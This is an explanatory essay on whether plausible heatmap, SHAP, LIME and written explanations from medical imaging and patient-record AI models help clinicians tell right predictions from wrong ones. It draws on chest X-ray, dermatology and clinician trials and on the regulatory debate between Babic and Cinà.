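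## Whether a plausible explanation is evidence for the diagnosis

A doctor at the bedside can't run tests on matched patients and sees only one prediction with one explanation. If the explanation looks sensible, the doctor may infer that the prediction is probably right. Some proposals would make this inference part of safety procedures. Gigiu (2025), in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, suggests adding SHAP and LIME explanations of single cases to the safety files of software used in Britain's National Health Service, as evidence that a model's reasoning matches clinical expectations.

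A sensible explanation is evidence for a diagnosis only if sensible explanations accompany right predictions more often than wrong ones. Suppose a model raises 100 alarms, of which 36 are right. If 90% of the right alarms and 90% of the wrong ones come with a sensible heatmap, then 36% of the alarms with a sensible heatmap are right, the same as for all alarms, so the heatmap doesn't help the doctor judge whether an alarm is right. If only 45% of the wrong alarms had a sensible heatmap, 53% of the alarms with one would be right, and the heatmap would be useful evidence.

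The explanation also has to provide information beyond the predicted risk, which the doctor can already see. A heatmap that looks better whenever the predicted risk is higher would only repeat that number.

### Chest films from three sites

In November 2026, Chapagai and colleagues tested whether sensible heatmaps accompany correct predictions. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on NIH chest films, then tested both on 25,554 other films from the NIH, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi, which they treated as one site. Each network classified up to 12 findings per film as present or absent, for a total of 303,768 classifications per network. Depending on the network and the site, between 47% and 66% of the findings classified as present were actually absent, so a warning sign for these errors would have been useful to doctors.

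To measure plausibility without asking a doctor about every film, the researchers calculated what they call anatomical enrichment:

enrichment = share of the heat inside the chest ÷ share of the image that the chest covers

Software outlined the lungs and heart and drew a slightly larger region around them to represent the chest. If that region covers 60% of a film and contains 90% of the heat, the enrichment is 1.5 (90 divided by 60). Heat spread evenly over the whole film gives an enrichment of 1.

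They then checked how well enrichment separated correct flags from wrong ones, and compared it with the network's confidence, meaning how far the predicted risk was from the cut-off for raising a flag. The table gives the AUROC of each measure for ranking correct flags above wrong ones:

| Site | Convolutional network: enrichment | Convolutional network: confidence | Transformer: enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
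| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 | 0.524 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | 0.536 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | 0.522 |

The transformer's confidence scored 0.660 at the NIH. Confidence was therefore modestly useful for identifying wrong flags, while enrichment was nearly useless except with the convolutional network in Hanoi. The researchers also tested LIME and SHAP maps on a smaller set of films and found much the same results.

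The researchers next built an error detector from the network's confidence and from how much its output changed when they mirrored the film. They tuned it on NIH patients and checked whether adding enrichment improved it. The largest gain in AUROC for flagging errors was 0.005, and the confidence intervals ruled out any gain above 0.011. In Hanoi, adding enrichment lowered the AUROC of the convolutional network's detector by 0.023.

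It got worse because the relation between enrichment and correctness had reversed. At the NIH, flags with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong than other flags with similar confidence, so the detector learned to treat enrichment as a sign of error. In Hanoi, flags with concentrated maps were more often right. Even when the researchers retuned the detector on the Hanoi films, enrichment didn't clearly improve it.

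Much of the reversal probably came from the mix of findings. Suppose flags for an enlarged heart always have concentrated maps, and are usually right in one hospital but usually wrong in another. Enrichment will then seem to predict correctness in the first hospital and error in the second, even though it can't distinguish correct enlarged-heart flags from incorrect ones in either. Consistent with this, when the researchers analyzed each finding separately, the convolutional network's typical enrichment score was 0.51 at the NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi.

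### Why wrong flags have sensible maps

A network raises a confident false alarm when something in the film, usually in the chest where a real lesion would also be, strongly resembles the disease. The convolutional network's median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct and wrong flags, and fewer than 3% of its flags had an enrichment below 1.

The maps changed almost completely when the researchers randomised the networks' final layers, so they did depend on what the networks had learned. But such a map can still lack any sign that the network is wrong.

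A sensible map can even be a bad sign when the network decides that a finding is absent. For the convolutional network, missed findings had more concentrated maps than correct negatives. A randomly chosen miss had higher enrichment than a randomly chosen correct negative 65% of the time at the NIH and 78% in Hanoi. In these misses, the network had found evidence of disease, but not enough to raise a flag. The network's confidence already captured most of this. When the researchers retuned the detector at each outside site, enrichment improved the detection of missed findings by up to 0.052, for the transformer at Stanford. A hospital would need its own labelled films to get that benefit, and Chapagai and colleagues think it should use them to reset the cut-offs instead. With its original cut-off, the convolutional network caught less than 1% of cases of fluid in the lungs at Stanford, although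 it still ranked those films well.

The study's main weakness is that enrichment is a crude substitute for a doctor's judgement. A radiologist would reject a map that highlights the left lung when the shadow is in the right one, but that map could have the same enrichment as a correct one. Because almost every map from the convolutional network was concentrated on the chest, the measure could do little to separate good maps from bad ones. The NIH labels, which software extracted from written reports, are also unreliable, so some of the "wrong" flags there may have been right. The results are strong evidence against trusting a diagnosis because its map is concentrated on the chest, but weaker evidence against relying on a careful reading of each map.

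### Maps that mark the right spot

Comparing a heatmap with a radiologist's outline is a finer test. Chapagai and colleagues cite two earlier studies of this kind. Arun and colleagues reported in 2021 that several heatmap methods failed tests of localisation, robustness and repeatability. Saporta and colleagues reported in 2022 that heatmaps located findings on chest X-rays less accurately than radiologists did.

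The newer study repeated the comparison on 520 findings from Stanford. When radiologists marked the most representative point of a finding, it fell inside other radiologists' outline 88.8% of the time. The brightest point of the Grad-CAM map did so 57.5% of the time for the convolutional network and 38.1% for the transformer. The rate varied widely by finding. For the convolutional network, the brightest point fell on an enlarged heart 96.4% of the time on NIH films, but on thickening of the lung's lining only 5.3% of the time on Hanoi films. The heart is large and in a predictable place, so a map that always peaked near the middle of the chest would also land on it often.

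For the convolutional network, the maps were more accurate for findings that it detected. At Stanford, the map's brightest point fell inside the outline for 68.7% of detected findings, compared with 54.1% of all outlined findings. This suggests that the network's correct flags often rest on the lesion itself. The transformer showed the reverse pattern, with 15.1% for detected findings and 36.8% for all outlined findings. But this calculation needs an outline, which exists only if the patient has the finding, so a doctor who doesn't yet know whether there is a lesion can't check whether the map has located it.

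A map can also mark a real abnormality when the diagnosis is wrong. Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026), in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, made 1,528 Integrated Gradients maps for three networks on chest X-rays from Hanoi. When a network predicted the wrong finding, its map still concentrated on abnormal regions more than chance would predict. A radiologist who saw a map highlight a visible shadow would have good reason to think the network had detected something, but no reason to think it had identified it correctly.

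Zain and colleagues also divided missed findings into those where the map was on the right region and those where it wasn't. For the only transformer among the three networks, the map was on the right region in 51.4% of the misses, including every missed enlarged heart. They conclude that overlap with a radiologist's box isn't evidence that the diagnosis is correct. Their method left out three important findings, including collapsed lungs. One of the three networks also narrowly failed the randomisation test, so its maps deserve less weight.

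### Clinicians with a biased model

These studies compare maps with labels without having doctors read the maps. Doctors might notice things that enrichment and overlap don't measure. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this in a randomised study with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including their chest films and laboratory results, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes.

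Each participant judged two cases without AI and six with it. In three of the six, the predictions came from a standard model, and in the other three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the participants also saw heatmaps. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. With AI, their accuracy changed by these amounts:

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
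|---|---|---|
| standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

One biased model gave a high risk of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the model's heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, well outside the lungs. A careful reader could have used the heatmaps to reject the prediction, but many participants followed it anyway.

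Unlike in the three-site study, where the maps looked fine when the network was wrong, these maps looked wrong and people didn't act on them. More faithful maps would not have helped, because these already pointed to the fault.

The study doesn't rule out that heatmaps give some protection. The estimated benefit with biased models was 2.3 points, but the confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heatmaps could have undone more than half of the damage or made it slightly worse. The participants also weren't radiologists and had only a few cases in which to learn what a bad map looks like.

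### Trials in which explanations helped

Several trials report better results with explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions more accurately with AI predictions and explanations than with predictions alone. The difference was statistically significant, but more experienced dermatologists didn't benefit more. An earlier study with 116 clinicians, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), found a slight link between experience and benefit. Clinicians in that study agreed with the AI on 79.5% of images with explanations and 77.1% without them.

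Agreeing with the AI more often improves accuracy only when the AI is right. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, participants saw only correct advice, so anything that persuaded them to follow it would have raised their accuracy, including an explanation with no connection to the model. The study can't show whether the explanations helped people tell good advice from bad, and its researchers acknowledge that wrong advice could have harmed performance.

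Acceptance has the same limitation as a measure. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) found that clinicians accepted a system's advice more readily with a clinical explanation than with the result alone or the result with a SHAP chart. Greater acceptance is useful to a company that wants doctors to use its product, but whether it is good for patients depends on how often the advice is right and whether clinicians accept it less readily when it is wrong.

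Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of imaging models. Explanations had a positive effect on trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly, and on diagnostic decisions in 23 of the 34 that measured those directly. Only six studies tested safety directly, for instance by including cases that the AI had got wrong, and only two of them found a benefit. The studies were mostly small, with a median of 10 clinicians, and the reviewers rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias.

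The better studies give less support to heatmaps. In one, the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's prediction. It was 88.5% when they also had a SmoothGrad heatmap, but that further rise wasn't statistically significant, and 31% of the changes the heatmaps prompted were incorrect. A larger experiment with 92 radiologists found that heatmaps didn't reduce reliance on wrong suggestions. The reviewers discuss this experiment but didn't count it because its designers had made the explanations by hand.

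Surveys give more favorable results than experiments. In one survey, 97 clinicians from several specialties considered the explanations trustworthy and easy to understand. (The review that reports this survey describes the method as Grad-CAM in its text but lists the study under SHAP and LIME in its table.) Such a survey can't show whether anyone's diagnoses improved. Clinicians' reports of their own understanding can also be wrong. In a study of 27 ophthalmologists, participants often overrated how well they understood what the explanations meant.

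Other kinds of explanation did better in the review, though mostly in small studies. In one study of 16 clinicians, showing them similar past cases raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. In another, ten clinicians were more accurate when they saw evidence both for and against a diagnosis. Ud Din and colleagues suggest that such displays work because they make the doctor compare alternatives; a heatmap presents only the case for the model's answer.

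### One explanation, right and wrong advice

The cleanest way to find out whether explanations help people tell right from wrong is to measure accuracy separately for each. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, did this with 623 members of the public, who looked at 12 photographs each and decided whether a spot was a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about 10 of the 12. Participants saw either its prediction and confidence alone, or those with one of three additions: a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from a language model. Their accuracy changed by these amounts, in percentage points:

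| Display | All images | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| prediction only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| heatmap | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

In the first column, every explanation helped, and the written one helped most. The other columns show that each addition made people follow the AI more, whether or not it was right. People gained overall because the AI was usually right. An explanation that helped them judge the advice would have raised the middle column and brought the last one closer to zero.

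The written explanations would therefore lose their advantage over the bare prediction if the AI were right less than about 58% of the time, assuming people reacted in the same way. The flags in the chest-film study were right between 34% and 53% of the time. Heatmaps differ from the bare prediction by less than one point in both columns, which may be due to chance.

The written explanations were persuasive because they were plausible. They rarely described signs that weren't there, but they often cited features that were only partly present or hard to see. In one case, the AI mistook a harmless but irregular mole for a melanoma, and the language model's explanation was that the mole's two halves didn't match. This sounded right because asymmetry is a real warning sign of melanoma. When the AI was correct, people's preference for written explanations over the other kinds was more noticeable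 for explanations that dermatologists had rated as poor.

Doctors behaved differently. In a second experiment, 153 primary care physicians named the most likely disease from a photograph, with dozens of conditions to choose from. Their accuracy was 11.5% without AI and rose by 21.5 percentage points with it. They improved most when the AI gave its prediction without an explanation. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) covers the version of the study that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. It likewise reports that clinicians did best without an explanation and resisted wrong advice better than the public did.

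The physicians' resistance to wrong AI advice may partly reflect the difficulty of the task. On their own they were right 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could drop by at most 11.5 points, while members of the public were right 69.7% of the time and their accuracy could fall much further. For both groups, wrong advice did more harm when people saw it before making their own diagnosis. A hospital could therefore have doctors enter a diagnosis before the AI's answer appears, without first settling which explanation is best.

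### The case against relying on explanations

Before most of these results existed, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that explanations can't reassure a doctor about an individual patient. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, set out the argument in order to answer it. It has four steps:

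1. Explanations can be useful for examining how a model behaves over many patients.
2. For a single patient, the doctor must decide whether the explanation makes sense, and often has no sound way to do so.
3. The doctor therefore falls back on intuition, such as recognising a diseased lung under the red patch, without knowing whether the model recognised the same thing.
4. Because nothing justifies that intuition, the explanation doesn't justify trusting the prediction.

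The evidence on images supports the third step, which is the important one. Zain and colleagues found that a correct map and a wrong one can both lie over the same real abnormality. The doctor supplies the diagnosis that seems to connect the map to the prediction. The argument holds even if the map is faithful. The three-site study used a type of convolutional network whose full activation map adds up to its score, yet its maps still failed to reveal wrong flags.

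In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues make a broader argument, aimed at regulators who might require explanations. They exempt models that are transparent by design and object only to post-hoc explanations:

1. The opaque model makes the diagnosis, and a separate algorithm, fitted to the model's outputs, produces the explanation.
2. The explanation can't match the model perfectly, or there would be no difference between the two. The reasons it gives may not be the model's actual reasons.
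3. Doctors who read it get a false sense of understanding, which Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding".
4. Explanations can change sharply after a tiny change in the input, so they are a poor basis for trust.
5. After a mistake, an imperfect explanation can mislead the people who investigate it.
6. Explanations also have costs. They encourage overconfidence, and a rule that requires them could keep accurate but complex models off the market.
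7. Medicine has other ways to establish that something works. Many doctors prescribe drugs without knowing the details of the trials, because they trust the regulators and experts who do.

They conclude that regulators should ask for well-designed clinical trials, at least for higher-risk devices, and should not insist on explanations.

The second premise describes surrogates such as LIME well but is too general, since a post-hoc statement about one patient can be exactly true of the model, as in the pneumonia example. The fourth premise is also weak, because a faithful explanation should change sharply when the model's output does. The sixth has the best support from later experiments, at least for the public. Babic and colleagues' case for trials doesn't depend on the weaker premises, because even a perfectly faithful explanation wouldn't show that a device improves diagnoses.

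As an alternative, they would let doctors change the inputs and see how the output changes, as a neonatologist and parents might do with a decision aid for a very premature baby. This is closer to an explanation than they suggest, because a doctor who enters a normal lactate and sees the predicted risk of sepsis halve has learned something true about the model. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the same kind of direct query in place of SHAP.

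Babic and colleagues also accept that accuracy isn't always the main concern. They would use a transparent model to decide which patients get a scarce dialysis machine, even if it were somewhat less accurate, because patients are entitled to know the rules in advance.

### Named features can be checked

Cinà and colleagues accept much of this criticism for images. A pixel has no meaning by itself, so a doctor who sees a highlighted kidney can't know whether the model recognised a kidney. But they argue that patient records are different. If an explanation lists body mass index and glucose, the doctor knows what those features are and can consider whether they are sensible reasons for the prediction. A doctor may also see that the model treated a worrying laboratory result as harmless, and decide not to trust the prediction.

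A feature-weight chart can be useful when the doctor knows something the model doesn't. Suppose the chart shows that a very high potassium reading accounts for most of a patient's predicted risk, and the doctor knows that the blood sample was damaged on the way to the laboratory, which can raise the reading. The doctor now has a good reason to reject the prediction. Without the chart, the doctor might not have connected the damaged sample to the high predicted risk. The chart helps here even though it doesn't show how often the model is right.

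An explanation that names medically sensible features can be plausible even when the prediction is wrong. Suppose a model predicts a high risk of sepsis for two patients, and its explanation for each lists a fast heart rate and raised lactate. One patient has sepsis, and the other has just had a seizure, which can cause both signs. The two explanations are equally plausible, and both are faithful if the model depends on those values. The doctor can tell the patients apart only by knowing about the seizure.

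A feature's name can also mislead about what the model used. A bar labelled "lactate" might reflect that nobody ordered the test, and conditional SHAP gave weight to body mass index in a model that didn't have it as an input. A doctor checking those charts against medical knowledge would have approved both. The check that Cinà and colleagues describe therefore works best when the explanation method gives weight only to the model's inputs and when missing tests are separate, labelled inputs.

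They also argue that explanations, like p-values, shouldn't be abandoned because people often misuse them, and that better training could reduce the misuse. They consider drugs a poor comparison for AI because hospitals already require specialist knowledge from people who operate complex equipment such as X-ray machines. In their view, explanations could also complement trials, which are slow and expensive, by helping developers discard clinically implausible models before a trial begins.

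The last suggestion is sound if developers treat the explanation as a reason to investigate. DeGrave and colleagues did this with heatmaps when they swapped the letters on COVID-19 films. Developers who rely on the explanation alone could discard a good model, such as one that counts a large breakfast as evidence against diabetes, or keep a bad one because its charts look sensible.

### What still divides them

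The two sides are closer on regulation than their papers' titles suggest. Babic and colleagues say that explainability should not be a strict requirement. Cinà and colleagues say that the field may not be mature enough for such a requirement, and propose allowing explanations as long as developers justify their choice of method. Both want thorough testing of the model's performance, see a use for explanations in research and development, and think well of transparent models. Rudin would require transparent models wherever they are as accurate as opaque ones.

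They disagree about what an individual doctor gains from an explanation, which is still an open empirical question for patient records. Cinà and colleagues argue about named features but report no measurements, and Chapagai and colleagues tested only images. In a direct test, doctors would see predictions from a patient-record model, half of them wrong, with the right and wrong ones matched for confidence. They would rate how sensible each explanation chart looked before learning the outcome. If sensible charts accompanied right predictions more often than wrong ones, inferring that a prediction is right from a sensible chart would be valid for that model. The test should also include cases where the doctor has information that the model lacks, since charts seem most likely to help there.

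The disagreement is also about what explanations are for. Cinà and colleagues worry that doctors will merely carry out whatever a trial has approved, and that people will lose control of a technology that can spread quickly and fail when the data change. They value oversight for more than its effect on diagnostic accuracy. Babic and colleagues think doctors can trust a diagnostic device as they trust an approved drug, except where fairness requires open rules.

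A change in the data can make a network less reliable, but the three-site study suggests that heatmaps are a poor way to detect this. When Chapagai and colleagues moved their networks to new hospitals, the typical heatmap changed for some findings, but those changes didn't show whether the networks had become less reliable. The networks' confidence was a better guide to which flags were false. In Hanoi, keeping only the more confident half of the convolutional network's flags lowered the share of false ones from 56.6% to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated heatmaps lowered it to 50.3%. At the NIH, choosing flags by their heatmaps was slightly worse than keeping them all.
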